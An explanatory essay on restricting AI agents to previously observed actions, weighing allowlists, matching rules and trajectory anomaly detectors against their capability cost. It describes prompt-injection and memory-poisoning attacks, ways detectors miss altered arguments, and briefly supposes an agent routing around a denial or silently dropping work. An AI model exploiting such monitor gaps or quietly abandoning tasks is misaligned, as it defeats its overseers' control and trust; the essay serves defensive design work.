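# The Capability Cost of Confining AI Agents to Previously Observed Behavior

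## Agents, allowlists and confinement to past behavior

An AI agent is an AI model that works in steps. It calls a software tool, reads the result and chooses the next step until it finishes the task or gives up. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and pay bills. An agent with the tools to do this can also delete the code, leak customer records or pay the wrong person, either by mistake or because someone has tricked it. One way to make an agent safer is to allow only actions that it, or people before it, have already taken without harm. Any new action is then blocked or held until a person reviews it, even if the agent needs it to do useful work.

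Organizations have long restricted office computers to a list of approved software, and they have learned a good deal about what such lists stop and what employees do when a list gets in their way. Confining an agent to its past behavior raises the same problem, except that the list contains actions instead of programs.

### From the model to the outside world

A hypothetical agent pays a company's supplier invoices. When an invoice arrives by email, the agent reads it, looks up the matching order in a database, compares the amounts and sends the payment. Reading the email, querying the database and sending the payment are each a tool call, which is one action together with its arguments. The payment's arguments are the supplier's name, the account number and the amount. The sequence of tool calls and results for one invoice is a trajectory.

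Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains how the company's Claude models use tools. The developer first tells the model which operations exist and what inputs each one takes. The model responds with a structured request that names a tool and supplies its arguments. Other software, not the model, then runs the operation and returns the result to the model. This loop repeats for as long as the model keeps requesting tools.

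A permission check can run after an agent requests an action and before the action is executed. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, a coding agent with such a check, describes rules that deny an action, require the user's approval for it, or allow it. The program checks the rules in that order and applies the first match, so a rule that denies every command for Amazon's cloud service overrides a narrower rule that allows one of them. Because the program enforces these rules rather than the model, prompt instructions that change what the model attempts do not change what the program allows.

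An administrator can work out in advance what access conventional software will need, because the code sets the order of its operations. But Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that agents compose their path while they work, so the plan is often incomplete when someone grants the authority to carry it out. Whoever writes an agent's rules therefore has to decide about steps that nobody has thought of yet. The invoice agent, for example, may find halfway through that an order is missing and look for it in old correspondence.

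### Lists and modes

The crudest way to decide what to allow is with a list. Software that uses an allowlist blocks everything not on the list, while software that uses a denylist, such as conventional antivirus software, blocks only what is on it. (Older texts say whitelist and blacklist.) *Guide to Application Whitelisting* (Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2015), a handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), adds the graylist, for items not yet established as harmless or malicious. Software may ask the user to decide about a graylisted item or alert an administrator.

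The classic argument for allowlists is that their mistakes are easier to notice. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, credits the principle to E. Glaser, who suggested it ten years earlier. A mistake in a mechanism that grants permission tends to block something legitimate, which people soon notice, whereas a mistake in one that lists exclusions tends to let something through and may go unnoticed in normal use. This is a good argument, but it depends on users complaining when they are blocked. *Sapien* (2026), a policy engine for agents, returns each denial to the agent so that it can correct itself without involving the user. If the agent then finds another route, or drops part of the job without saying so, the mistaken refusal may go unnoticed too.

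Software can also apply a list in monitoring mode, which Sedgewick and colleagues call audit mode. In this mode it lets everything run and logs what the list does not cover. In enforcement mode it blocks unlisted items or, in a milder form, asks someone to accept or reject them. A month of monitoring would show the invoice company which payments a rule would have stopped. Suppliers would still be paid as usual, but any fraudulent payments would also go through. NIST's handbook recommends monitoring as a trial before enforcement.

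### Confinement to precedent

An administrator can write an allowlist by judging what the job requires, or can base it on what was observed in the past. Sedgewick and colleagues describe the second method for software, which is to scan a clean machine and treat what is on it as the known good baseline. Confinement to precedent applies this method to an agent's actions. It is a rule that blocks or holds for review any action that matches no precedent, where a precedent is an earlier recorded action or trajectory accepted as harmless. Actions held for review form a kind of graylist.

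Let *H* be the set of precedents. The rule permits an action *a* only if some *h* in *H* matches it, but does not specify what *H* includes or what counts as a match. Useful rules lie between two extremes. If only an identical action matches, the invoice agent can only repeat old payments to the cent. If any use of the same tool matches, a single past payment permits every future one.

(The word "confinement" has an older sense in computer security, which Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary records: letting a borrowed program read data while making sure it cannot release them. Here the past does the confining.)

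*AgentGuardian* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) describes a working system of this kind. During a staging period, users give the agent valid work while software logs what it does. From the logs, the software draws a graph of the tools, with an arrow from one tool to another only if the second directly followed the first in at least one recorded run. After staging, the software treats any step without an arrow as a violation and raises an alert or may end the run. It also learns which inputs each tool received, but it has to generalize from them because nobody can list every destination that a travel agent might look up, or every email address in a large company. A pattern that accepts any address at the company's own domain is more practical.

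Abaev and colleagues assume that nothing misleading happens during staging. They can drop rare inputs automatically or have IT staff review them, but their approach still depends heavily on that assumption. If a bad payment gets into the staging logs and stays there, it becomes a precedent. The NIST handbook similarly warns that building a software baseline from a machine that is not clean may put malware on the allowlist.

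Other designs use past runs differently. *RATION* (2026) uses past runs of similar tasks to set a tool allowlist and to cap the number of calls and the amount of text the model processes. It adds explicit limits from the user's request, such as the one address to which an email may go. In *Get Experience from Practice*, Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) propose having the agent replay past runs more directly. Their system records a successful run, condenses it into a reusable "experience" with safety checks attached, and uses it to guide later runs. They note that an experience fails after even a slight change in the situation if it is too concrete, and that a weak model fills in the details wrongly if it is too abstract.

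*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes a theoretical version of this problem. It starts from the simplest rule, which is that an agent may take only actions it has seen a mentor take in the current state. This may be enough for a weak agent in a simple world. In a complex world, exactly the same state rarely recurs, so the rule would forbid nearly every action. And if the world changes, an action that was safe before may no longer be safe.

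Cohen and Hutter's own agent reasons about consequences instead. It weights candidate models of the world by their probability given the evidence, then selects the most probable ones until their combined weight reaches a fixed share β of the total, say 95 percent. It follows the policy whose worst result across those models is best. When the mentor seems likely to do much better, the agent lets the mentor decide. Cohen and Hutter prove that, for a suitable set of models and a high enough β, the agent will never be the first to cause a given kind of event, with probability arbitrarily close to 1. They also prove that the probability of its asking the mentor falls toward zero over time. But the full calculation is intractable, and their theorem concerns events that have never happened, whereas practical systems compare actions because their records are logs of actions.

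A permission also differs from a precedent because it can cover acts that nobody has performed. "May pay registered suppliers" covers a supplier who registered this morning, while a log of last year's payments does not. The difference shrinks when someone groups actions together. When a Claude Code user approves the command that runs a project's tests, the program offers to stop asking about it. If the user accepts, the program saves a rule ending in a wildcard, which permits every command that begins with the same words, including commands nobody has run.

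### The supplier who changed banks

The invoice agent has a year of logged actions. An invoice arrives from a regular supplier with a new account number and a note saying the firm has changed banks. Every logged payment to this supplier went to the old account. The order is genuine and the sum is about right.

A sandbox would not stop this payment, because an invoice agent must be able to reach the payment system from inside its sandbox to do its job. NIST's glossary entry *Sandbox* defines the term as a restricted environment that lets software use only the system resources it is authorized to use. OpenAI's coding agent Codex runs in a sandbox that determines which files it can change and whether its commands can use the network. OpenAI's *Sandbox* describes the rules for when the agent must stop and ask as a separate control.

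Least privilege, at least in its usual form, would not catch the new account number either. Saltzer and Schroeder stated the principle in 1975, and NIST's *least privilege* entry still gives it in nearly the same words: every program and user should have only the privileges the job requires. It limits which resources an agent may reach. This agent's job is to pay suppliers, and the payee is a supplier, so the payment is within its privileges. An administrator could catch the new account by narrowing the privilege to a list of account numbers, but if the list came from past payments, that would also be confinement to precedent.

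The third control that people confuse with precedent is a plan fixed at the start of the task. It is mainly used against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant whose user wants today's schedule sent to the boss. Before opening the calendar, the assistant commits to two calls, one to read today's entries and one to email them to the boss. A malicious calendar entry cannot add a third call or change the recipient, though it can still rewrite the body of the email. *Sapien* takes a related approach, in which a model writes the rules for each task from the user's request and the tools' documentation before the agent begins.

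A plan of this kind limits the agent to steps chosen in advance, which can include steps that have never been taken before. The invoice agent's plan would be to read the invoice, find the order and pay. But the account number comes from the invoice, so a payment to the new number would still follow the plan. A rule that checks account numbers against the log would block it.

Stopping it is clearly right if the message is a fraud. Nacha, which governs the main US network for transfers between bank accounts, calls this trick vendor impersonation fraud. It begins with an unsolicited request, apparently from a valid contractor, to update the contractor's payment details (Nacha, 2019). It is part of the wider crime of business email compromise, in which criminals use fake or hijacked business email to get money sent to them. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) lists $3 billion in losses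 to business email compromise for 2025, more than for any other type of crime except investment fraud.

If the supplier really has changed banks, the rule delays payment to an honest firm, and someone in accounts has to sort it out. The rule also still permits a payment to the old account, which the supplier may have closed. A precedent is much like the remembered result of an earlier authority check. Saltzer and Schroeder advised skepticism toward any system that saves time by remembering such results, because the authority may have changed since.

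A phone call can distinguish a genuine change of bank details from a fraudulent one when the invoice cannot. IC3's *Business Email Compromise Contributes To Large Scale Business Losses Nationwide* advises verifying every change of bank details and phoning the person who asked before complying with an emailed request for payment. An archived FBI page, *Business Email Compromise*, also warns readers to be especially wary of anyone who presses for speed, though an honest supplier with wages to pay may do the same. Once someone has confirmed the new account by phone, it can go into the record as a precedent, and next month's payment will pass without trouble.

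For a single payment, blocking tends to lose less money than paying at once. Suppose an invoice is for $40,000, which the company could never recover if the invoice were fraudulent, and a needless delay costs $200 in staff time and late fees (both figures are invented). If *p* is the probability of fraud, paying at once loses 40,000*p* on average and blocking loses 200(1 − *p*). Blocking is cheaper when *p* exceeds 200/40,200, or about one in two hundred. It is harder to justify when an agent tries to open a file for the first time, because the likely harm may be close to nothing and the interruption costs just as much.

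A false block stops a harmless and useful action. False blocks make up much of a restriction's capability cost, which is the loss in completed tasks, money, time and human attention compared with the same agent unrestricted. Strict matching against past behavior catches more of the harm that looks new, but it also produces more false blocks. Looser matching restores usefulness by treating more new actions as familiar, but a payment redirected by a forged change of bank details can then pass as another payment to a known supplier. Sending doubtful cases to a person helps only while that person has time to check them properly. The capability cost of the whole arrangement depends on how often legitimate work involves new actions, and the protection it provides depends on how often harmful actions are new.

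## What counts as the same action

Two payments with the same supplier, account and amount still differ in date and invoice number. A rule that compares new actions with past ones therefore has to ignore some differences. How much capability the agent loses and how much protection the rule provides both depend on which differences it ignores.

Let *g*(*a*) be the part of an action *a* that the rule checks. The rule permits *a* if *g*(*a*) = *g*(*h*) for some precedent *h* in *H*. Adding precedents to *H* expands what is permitted one observed case at a time, while changing *g*, for example to ignore the amount of a payment, can permit thousands of unseen actions at once.

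### Six levels of matching

Suppose that in March the invoice agent read an invoice from a paper supplier, found the matching order and paid $1,840 to the supplier's account. The level at which the rule compares actions determines what the agent may do in April based on this run.

| What the rule compares | Permitted because of the March run | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Exact call with arguments | Paying $1,840 to the same account for the same invoice | April's invoice for $1,910 |
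| Call with bounded arguments | Any payment to that account up to, say, $5,000 | A payment of $6,000, or any payment to a new account |
| Tool | Any payment to anyone | Deleting a supplier's record |
| Sequence of tools | Any payment that directly follows an order lookup | A payment with no lookup before it |
| Whole workflow | A new supplier's invoice, if every step from email to payment is the usual one | Searching old correspondence for a missing order |
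| Kind of task | Any step that plausibly helps to pay a supplier | Changing an employee's salary |

The exact rule is nearly useless for payments but works better for actions that can sensibly be repeated unchanged, such as looking up an order. The obvious remedy is to let arguments vary within bounds, which can differ from one argument to the next. A sensible rule for payments might allow only known account numbers, any amount up to a ceiling and any reference text. Administrators of approved-software lists make a similar choice when they decide whether to identify a program by its file path, its publisher or a hash (a fingerprint computed from its contents).

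Matching by tool lets an attacker do far more. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a formal study of defenses, describes an assistant that may send a message only after its user, Alice, approves. If her approval covers the tool, the next message can have any content, so an injected instruction can send out private data. That message also uses up the approval, so the monitor then blocks Alice's own reply. If her approval covers the exact message, an injected call can only send that same message.

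In *ToolFence*, Li, Cao and Xiao (2026) call this kind of attack within-tool hijacking, in which the attacker keeps the tool the user intended but changes a recipient or destination. ToolFence's permissions specify, among other things, which sources an argument may come from. *Agent-Sentry* (2026), a system that comes close to confinement to precedent, also tracks the origin of each argument. It allows known values from trusted sources and sends new values, or values from untrusted sources, to a further check. Under such a rule, the paper supplier's account number would pass if the agent took it from the company's supplier register, but would need a further check if the agent copied it from an email.

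How much a tool-level match permits also depends on the tool. A payment tool can only make payments, but a tool that runs any command can do almost anything the computer can do, so one harmless use of it is poor evidence that the next will be harmless.

The levels in the table do not run steadily from strict to loose. For example, a sequence rule may block a correct payment because the agent skipped the lookup, yet allow a payment to a criminal who has copied a genuine order number. A designer can combine levels to close such gaps, as Abaev and colleagues do by checking both the order of the tools and their inputs, but each added condition can also block legitimate work. When actions only have to match the kind of task, past runs hardly constrain the agent. What it may do then depends more on someone's judgment of whether a step plausibly helps to pay a supplier than on the log.

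### Recording work and replaying it

Feng and colleagues propose AgentRR, a record-and-replay system that keeps records at several levels and switches between them. Their stated aim is "constraining agent intelligence within safe, successful experiences", which they call bounded intelligence.

First, a person or an agent does the task while software records each action and the state of the application around it. The software stores in detail the parts of the page that the action touched, and stores the rest more roughly. The recording forms a path through a diagram in which points are states and arrows are actions.

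Next, the system replays the recordings to see whether they still work, and a language model condenses them into experiences. A low-level experience is a script or a series of calls, with variables for the values that change between jobs. A high-level experience describes the current state, the next step and the conditions to check, without tying them to a particular page layout. This stage also produces the check functions, which test whether a step stays within bounds. A check function might confirm that the agent has filled in the fields that another field depends on, or that a value matches the user's request. It can be code or a written description that a small model applies. The design's safety depends on these functions, so Feng and colleagues want people to audit them.

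When a new task arrives, the agent uses the lowest-level experience that still fits, because low-level experiences are fast and require little of the model. If a redesigned web page breaks the script, the agent falls back on a high-level experience and works out the clicks itself. Feng and colleagues keep several levels because they think no single recorded plan or trace can be both reliable and general. But after a fallback the agent may well take steps that appear in no recording. The check functions then set the limits, so how confined the agent is depends on how strict they are.

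AgentRR was demonstrated on a single online form. A user recorded two ways of filling it in, one in the order of the fields and one out of order. Feng and colleagues report that OpenAI's computer-using agent spent about three minutes on the form without completing it, while AgentRR filled it in quickly from a description in ordinary language. They give no success rate. They only propose a shared store of experiences and the use of strong models to record work for weak ones.

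In the demonstration, the check function blocks the agent from filling in the "date" field after the "gate" field because neither recording used that order, even though the form would accept it. Feng and colleagues defend strict ordering where an arbitrary order could spoil the task, and perhaps it could here. If not, this is a false block, and the agent loses a valid action only because the user happened to record two runs instead of three. Feng and colleagues call the conflict between generalization and safety a fundamental tension, and their prototype handles only repetitive jobs such as forms, hotel bookings and online purchases.

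### Normal behavior in ordinary programs

Security researchers were learning what normal behavior looks like from records long before AI agents existed. Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues did this with system calls in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (1996). System calls are a running program's requests to the operating system, such as opening or reading a file.

Their method records which pairs of calls occur within a short distance of each other, and in what order. In their worked example, a normal run consists of the calls open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap and close, and the software records which calls came one, two and three places after each call. If a new run has "open" in fourth place instead of "mmap", four of its pairs are missing from the record. A run of *L* calls with a lookahead of *k* contains *k*(*L* − (*k* + 1)/2) pairs, here 3 × (8 − 2) = 18, so the mismatch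 is 4/18, or 22 percent.

Forrest and colleagues built such a record for sendmail, a mail-delivery program, from 112 test messages. The messages produced more than 1.5 million system calls but only about 1,500 distinct entries, and almost no new entries appeared after the first 3,000 or so calls. Successful intrusions into sendmail and a printing program produced mismatch rates of 0.3 to 4.2 percent at the same window size, which is impressive for a method that ignores arguments. Normal mail produced no mismatches, but this was guaranteed because the team added every mismatch from a normal message to the record. They had not yet tried the method on a mail server in daily use.

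The approach suited sendmail because most programs have fixed code, with system calls at fixed places. An agent chooses each step as it goes, so the order of its steps can change for good reasons. Forrest and colleagues expected each record to hold only for one software version, configuration and pattern of use, and they did not allow for normal behavior to change over time. They also recognized that a definition of normal can be too narrow or too broad.

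Critics later faulted system-call monitoring mainly because it raised false alarms and because attackers could imitate normal sequences. Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson examined the wider field in *Outside the Closed World* (2010), asking why network operators so rarely used the learned anomaly detectors that researchers kept publishing. Part of their answer was that normal network traffic varies so much that most unusual events are harmless. False alarms also waste a lot of time, because an analyst has to investigate each alarm, and one that reports only that something is unusual gives the analyst little to go on. They added that machine learning is better at recognizing things similar to its training examples than at finding things unlike them.

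### What agent detectors learn

Recent detectors apply the same idea to the trajectories of AI agents, but they differ in what they treat as normal. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to confinement to precedent because it learns only from harmless runs. It sorts an agent's tools into layers by the order in which past runs used them, then cuts the runs into short units. A language model summarizes the conditions under which each unit occurred. If a clinic's agent has sent one patient with knee pain and another with arm pain to orthopedics, the system merges the two cases into one rule. A new run must use its tools in a known order and meet the conditions. If the agent sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department, the run fails the second test even though it used its tools in a known order.

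Liu, Ruan and colleagues tested the system on a clinic agent and a purchasing agent, and collected 1,300 harmless and 300 abnormal runs for each. They produced the abnormal runs by giving the agents improper tasks or tampering with the tools' responses. They do not state a false-alarm rate, but it follows from their accuracy, precision (the share of flagged runs that were abnormal) and recall (the share of abnormal runs that were flagged). With DeepSeek-V3 as the language model, the system flagged about 3 percent of harmless clinic runs and 7 percent of harmless purchasing runs. Across all five models they tested, the rate ranged from about 1 to 36 percent.

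Harmful runs are presumably rare, so even a 3 percent false-alarm rate can make most alarms false. If ten runs in 10,000 are harmful and the detector catches all ten, it also flags about 300 harmless ones, and roughly 97 in 100 alarms are false.

Advani (2026), in *Trajectory Guard*, also trained a detector only on good runs, using 5,752 of them. The detector learned to match each task with its own plan, and to compress and reconstruct sequences of steps. It treats a poor match or a poor reconstruction as a sign of trouble. For the main test, GPT-5 inserted one to three wrong steps into good runs, such as closing a music app halfway through a search of the music charts. The detector reached a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.91, which implies false alarms on about 5 percent of good runs. Precision dropped on runs of more than ten steps. Advani also tested the detector on two outside collections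 of failed or attacked runs, where it caught 86 and 92 percent. Neither collection included normal runs, so these tests could not measure false alarms.

*TrajAD* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that judges whether an agent's run is sound, not whether its actions are new. The team took good runs, introduced an error at a chosen step and had a language model continue from there. The resulting dataset had more than 63,000 runs, half of them good and half spoiled, and the team set aside a tenth for testing and trained on the rest. A run is abnormal if it fails, wastes steps or continues when it should have stopped. By this standard, a sound solution is normal even if nobody has tried it before, and a pointless detour is abnormal even if the agent takes it every day. Precision and recall were both a little under 83 percent, and the detector located the error exactly in 54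 percent of cases. It also did well on a whole field of tasks left out of its training, although it was worse at locating the errors there. A model can apparently learn to recognize some bad work in unfamiliar settings, which no list of precedents can do.

These tests depend on errors that researchers or their models invented, except for 184 logs of real failures in one of Advani's outside collections. Some invented errors, such as an app closing at the wrong moment, are easy to spot. When one model generates strange steps and another looks for them, both may classify the same kinds of steps as strange, and Advani acknowledges a risk of circularity. Harmless runs matter more than errors for measuring capability cost, and test sets often draw them from the same tasks as the training data.

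Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, measured how much testing a detector on its training tasks inflates its results. The measure was the chance that the detector ranks a randomly chosen attacked session above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. A detector that saw which tools the agent called, but not the content of the calls, scored 0.90 on tasks that also appeared in training and 0.64 on tasks that did not. It had apparently learned which tools went with which task, and little about attacks. A confined agent is most likely to need something new on unfamiliar tasks, so a false-alarm rate measured on familiar tasks will probably be too low.

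A detector's results on one kind of harmless material also fail to predict its results on another. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) examines detectors that look for injected instructions rather than novelty, but the finding applies to novelty detectors too. ProtectAI v2, one case where results varied widely, flagged 1.2 percent of ordinary emails and 30.1 percent of the harmless tool outputs in an agent benchmark, which was enough to stop 69 percent of the benchmark's tasks.

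Changing the alarm threshold may not help either. *DriftNet* (2026) reports that its trajectory detector raised 14 false alarms in testing, some over visits to unfamiliar websites and others over routine patches, cleanup and log inspection. The detector assigned 12 of the 14 a probability above 0.99 of being attacks.

### Hard cases

Suppose a coding agent that has deleted hundreds of temporary files uses the same command on a customer database. A tool-level rule permits it. A learned detector may well miss it too, even if it reads the arguments, because replacing one file path with another barely changes the text of a call, even when it greatly changes the consequences. Zavrak's detector caught 87 percent of attacks that altered both the inputs and the outputs of tools, but only 37 percent of those that altered the inputs alone.

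Treating every new target as suspicious does not work either. Leong (2026), in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, studied attacks that plant false information in an agent's memory, so that the agent later looks it up and emails data to the attacker. Legitimate work also often involves looking something up and then sending an email, so an alarm on that pattern flagged 24.7 to 57.6 percent of harmless sessions in an experiment with 13 models. A check on the recipient flagged all 129 legitimate emails to outside businesses, and the two tests combined still flagged 45 percent. A better rule would group targets by the damage a mistake could do. An action on one temporary file would then count as precedent for the same action on another, but a database would need its own precedent.

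An agent can take familiar steps in a new sequence. If the invoice agent pays before looking up the order, every step is familiar, but the lookup can no longer prevent a wrong payment. Liu, Ruan and colleagues describe a staged attack that made a company's code-checking agent write its report before verifying the findings. Their system caught 132 of 140 such disturbances.

Other changes of order are harmless. The clinic agent may consult orthopedics and psychiatry in either order, and TraceAegis treats the two steps as interchangeable once both orders appear in its logs. Order matters when one step depends on another, but a log is weak evidence of dependence. If someone filled in "date" before "gate" in both recordings of a form, "gate" may depend on "date", or the person may just have a habit of filling them in that order. Someone who knows the form can tell which explanation is right, and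 a third recording might also settle it.

**A new mathematical result from ordinary calculations.** Suppose an agent proves a new theorem with algebra software that it has used thousands of times. It expands, factors and checks cases as it has before, and only the expressions and the result are new. An exact rule would block both this proof and a homework exercise, because each contains expressions nobody has typed before. A tool-level rule would permit both.

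How much capability an agent loses to confinement therefore depends little on how original its work is. An agent may make a discovery using only previously observed tool calls, yet be unable to make a routine payment to a new supplier of printer paper. The restriction affects the mathematician's agent only when it needs a new software package or access to another machine. A rule that restricts only tool calls also doesn't control what the calculations reveal, which could be a way to break a cipher.

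If a company replaces the model behind its invoice agent, the new model may make a payment identical to one in the agent's log. Taken by itself, this is the same action, with the same effect on the bank account. But the log also reflects how the old model decided when to pay, and the new model may decide differently.

When a company replaces its model, how much an old precedent still counts depends on how narrowly the rule matches actions. A rule that fixes the account, caps the amount and requires a matching order leaves the model little to decide, so its precedents should hold fairly well for a new one. A rule that permits any payment because past payments were harmless relied on the old model to choose the payee, so its record is mostly evidence about that model. Feng and colleagues' design fits this distinction, since it gives detailed scripts to weaker models and abstract plans to stronger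 ones. The company could keep its precedents for tightly bounded calls and put the looser ones back into monitoring mode until the new model has a record.

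## How often useful work needs something new

Once a company has decided which differences between actions to ignore, it can measure the novelty rate, *p*, which is the share of its agent's legitimate actions that match nothing in the record. At a novelty rate of 1 percent, an agent needs to do something new about once in a hundred steps. If the agent is confined to precedent, how much work this prevents depends on how many steps a task takes.

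Suppose a task takes *n* tool calls, and each call has the same probability *p* of being new, regardless of the calls before it. Then all the calls are familiar with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If the rule blocks every new call and a single block ends the task, this is also the share of otherwise achievable tasks that the agent can still finish.

| Novelty rate | 7 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
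|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 95% | 90% | 37% |
| 1% | 93% | 61% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 10% | 48% | 0.5% | under 0.01% | practically none |

A novelty rate of 1 percent stops few seven-step tasks but almost two-thirds of 100-step tasks. The share of tasks that pass depends almost entirely on *np*, the average number of new steps per task, which is why 37 percent appears twice in the table. If tasks become ten times as long, the novelty rate must fall to a tenth of its previous value for the same share to pass.

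### How many steps a task takes

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people who build agents and found that 68 percent of deployed systems took at most ten steps before a person intervened. The builders deliberately kept runs short, trading capability for control. If each step had a 1 percent chance of involving something new, about 90 percent of ten-step runs would contain nothing new.

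Session length varies widely among the agents in Microsoft's office products. In *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads*, Arya, Bari and colleagues (2026) analyzed logs from the summer of 2026. The median session had 10 tool calls for a coding agent and one model call for a general assistant. For a research agent, the median was 13 model calls, and about one session in a hundred had 160 or more.

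In three collections of coding-agent data, each request led to an average of about 9 to 11 actions or tool calls. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, in which each prompt led to about 10 actions on average and sometimes to more than 100. *TraceLab* (2026) reports an average of 11 tool calls per request. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers sessions from open-source developers, with 2 million tool calls for 229,000 prompts, or about nine per prompt.

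A session usually contains several requests, though. *AgentLogs* (2026), a collection of logs from cloud agents on the code-hosting site GitHub, averages 45.6 tool calls per session. *TraceDance* (2026) found an average of 52.4 for Claude Code, and the SWE-chat totals give an average of about 110. With a novelty rate of 1 percent, a coding agent would get through about 90 percent of ten-call requests without a block, but only about 60 percent of 50-call sessions. The session figure matters more if the user has no use for a partly finished job. Some jobs are far longer. In *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), a benchmark in which a simulated user keeps asking for changes, one of the longest runs took over 1,000 steps.

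Applying the formula to an average length overstates the loss when task lengths vary. Suppose half of an agent's tasks take 10 steps and half take 190, for an average of 100. At a rate of 1 percent per step, 90 percent of the short tasks and 15 percent of the long ones pass, or 53 percent overall. The formula gives 37 percent for the average length. A company can avoid this error by applying the formula to each length separately and then averaging the results.

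The company also has to decide what counts as a step. *DeployBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can get research software running, reports that the model Grok-4.20 issued only 10.4 shell commands per task on average, but these chained together 115.3 smaller commands. Counting whole commands gives a small *n* but a high *p*, since one unfamiliar part makes the whole chain new. Either unit works if the company uses it for both *n* and *p*.

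### Estimating the rate from a log

The Good-Turing rule estimates *p*, the chance that the next action is new, by dividing the number of actions seen exactly once, called singletons, by the total number of actions seen, including repeats. If the invoice company's log has 10,000 actions and 120 of them are singletons, the estimate is 1.2 percent. At that rate, about 89 percent of ten-step tasks and 30 percent of 100-step tasks would pass.

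Removing one action at random from the log shows why this works. The action has no match among the other 9,999 only if it was a singleton, and the chance of that is 120 in 10,000. The agent's next action has nearly the same chance of having no match in the log, as long as it comes from the same kind of work. The company doesn't need to know what the missing actions are or how many exist.

Whether an action counts as "seen exactly once" depends on how closely actions must match, so one log yields a different novelty rate for each matching rule. If only exact arguments count as a match, the rate can be very high. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examines a day's logs from an agent that answers questions by searching the web. Of its distinct search queries, 27 percent recurred across sessions, and these made up 67.3 percent of the 373,678 searches.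 The other 32.7 percent of searches used queries that appeared in only one session. If nearly all of those queries appeared only once, the next query has about a one-in-three chance of being new. The same calculation for web pages fetched by an office agent gives 36 percent. At the search agent's rate, a session with three searches would have only a 30 percent chance of containing no new query. A log longer than one day would lower both chances of something new, but probably not enough to make exact matching practical for searches.

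Matching by tool gives almost the opposite result. *TRACER* (2026), a study of how agents find the right tool, describes one set of 1,554 benchmark tasks in which agents made 7,128 calls to 128 tools. Five tools accounted for half the calls, and 27 accounted for four-fifths. The other 101 averaged about 14 calls each, so probably few of them were called only once. Once an agent has used all its tools, the novelty rate at this level is zero until someone adds a new one.

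Real coding work looks just as repetitive when only the kinds of tools are counted. In the SWE-chat data, seven categories, including reading files, editing them and running various shell commands, make up 81 percent of calls. The requests themselves vary much more. When Baumann and colleagues grouped prompts by topic, 52 percent fitted none of the 20 groups, although the method recognized only groups of at least 520 prompts. A novelty rate is therefore of little use without the matching rule that produced it, because a company could report a rate near zero or above 30 percent for much the same work.

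A raw log also contains mistyped commands and abandoned attempts. These are often singletons, so they inflate the estimate of the novelty rate, which concerns only legitimate actions. The effect could be large for coding agents, since only 59 percent of the code they wrote in SWE-chat ended up in users' commits. Anyone estimating the rate should first remove the obvious failures, or at least check a sample of the singletons to see how many were useful.

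### Why the list keeps growing

Each new action that turns out to be harmless can go on the list, so the novelty rate should fall with time. If it starts at 1.2 percent, the next 10,000 actions will add somewhat fewer than 120 entries. How quickly the rate falls depends on how many rare actions the work involves. The mail program that Forrest and colleagues monitored soon produced almost nothing new, but an agent's arguments include names, addresses and file paths, and new ones keep appearing.

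If the number of distinct actions grows with the square root of the number logged, which is plausible when a few actions are common and many are rare, halving the novelty rate takes four times as many records. The invoice company would need a million logged actions instead of 10,000 to get from 1.2 percent to 0.12 percent, and by then some of the early ones would be years old.

The Good-Turing estimate holds only while new actions come from the same mix as the old ones. A log kept from February to November contains no year-end accounts, however many invoices it covers. The mix can also change permanently within months. Anthropic found that the share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33 to 19 percent between October 2025 and April 2026, while writing and data analysis together rose from about 10 to 20 percent. A novelty rate estimated from the October sessions would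 have had little bearing on much of April's work. A software update can change the mix overnight by renaming a command that the agent uses every day.

Replacing the model changes the mix of actions even if the work stays the same. *AOS-Bench* (2026) gave different models the same streams of tasks to manage. On a workload of 30 tasks, Anthropic's Opus requested the next task 69 times and delegated work to other agents 20 times. DeepSeek requested the next task three times, never delegated and made 84 percent of its calls through the shell. A list of actions observed in DeepSeek's runs would not have included Opus's delegations. Companies already have a related problem without such a list. Pan and colleagues report that newer models can break existing agent workflows, so some teams keep old models running alongside the new ones.

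### How often people needed something new

Two older studies give a rough idea of how often people using ordinary computers go beyond what a list covers. In *CodeShield* (Gates, Li and colleagues, 2012), 38 people ran an allowlisting program on their own Windows laptops for six weeks. In normal mode, the program blocked any software not on its list, but it automatically added software that had a trusted signature or came from a trusted installer. To add anything else, users had to switch to an installation mode, which added every program that ran.

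Purdue University's lecture slides *Malware Defense & Intrusion Detection* report how often study participants switched modes on a laptop. Those who could switch easily did so a median of 17 times, or about once every two and a half days. Those who had to restart the laptop to switch did so a median of 3.5 times, or once every 12 days.

One group probably didn't need almost five times as much new software as the other. People who had to restart may have saved up their installations or gone without, and people with the easy switch sometimes used it needlessly (the slides give a median of 13 useful switches in that group). The number of requests therefore depends on how hard it is to ask, as well as on how often something new comes up. This is a good reason to estimate an agent's novelty rate in monitoring mode, before the agent or its users have adapted to being blocked. Seven participants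 were still using CodeShield at least three months after the study ended. The one who kept it longest switched only eight times in 203 days, so it may have suited people who rarely install anything.

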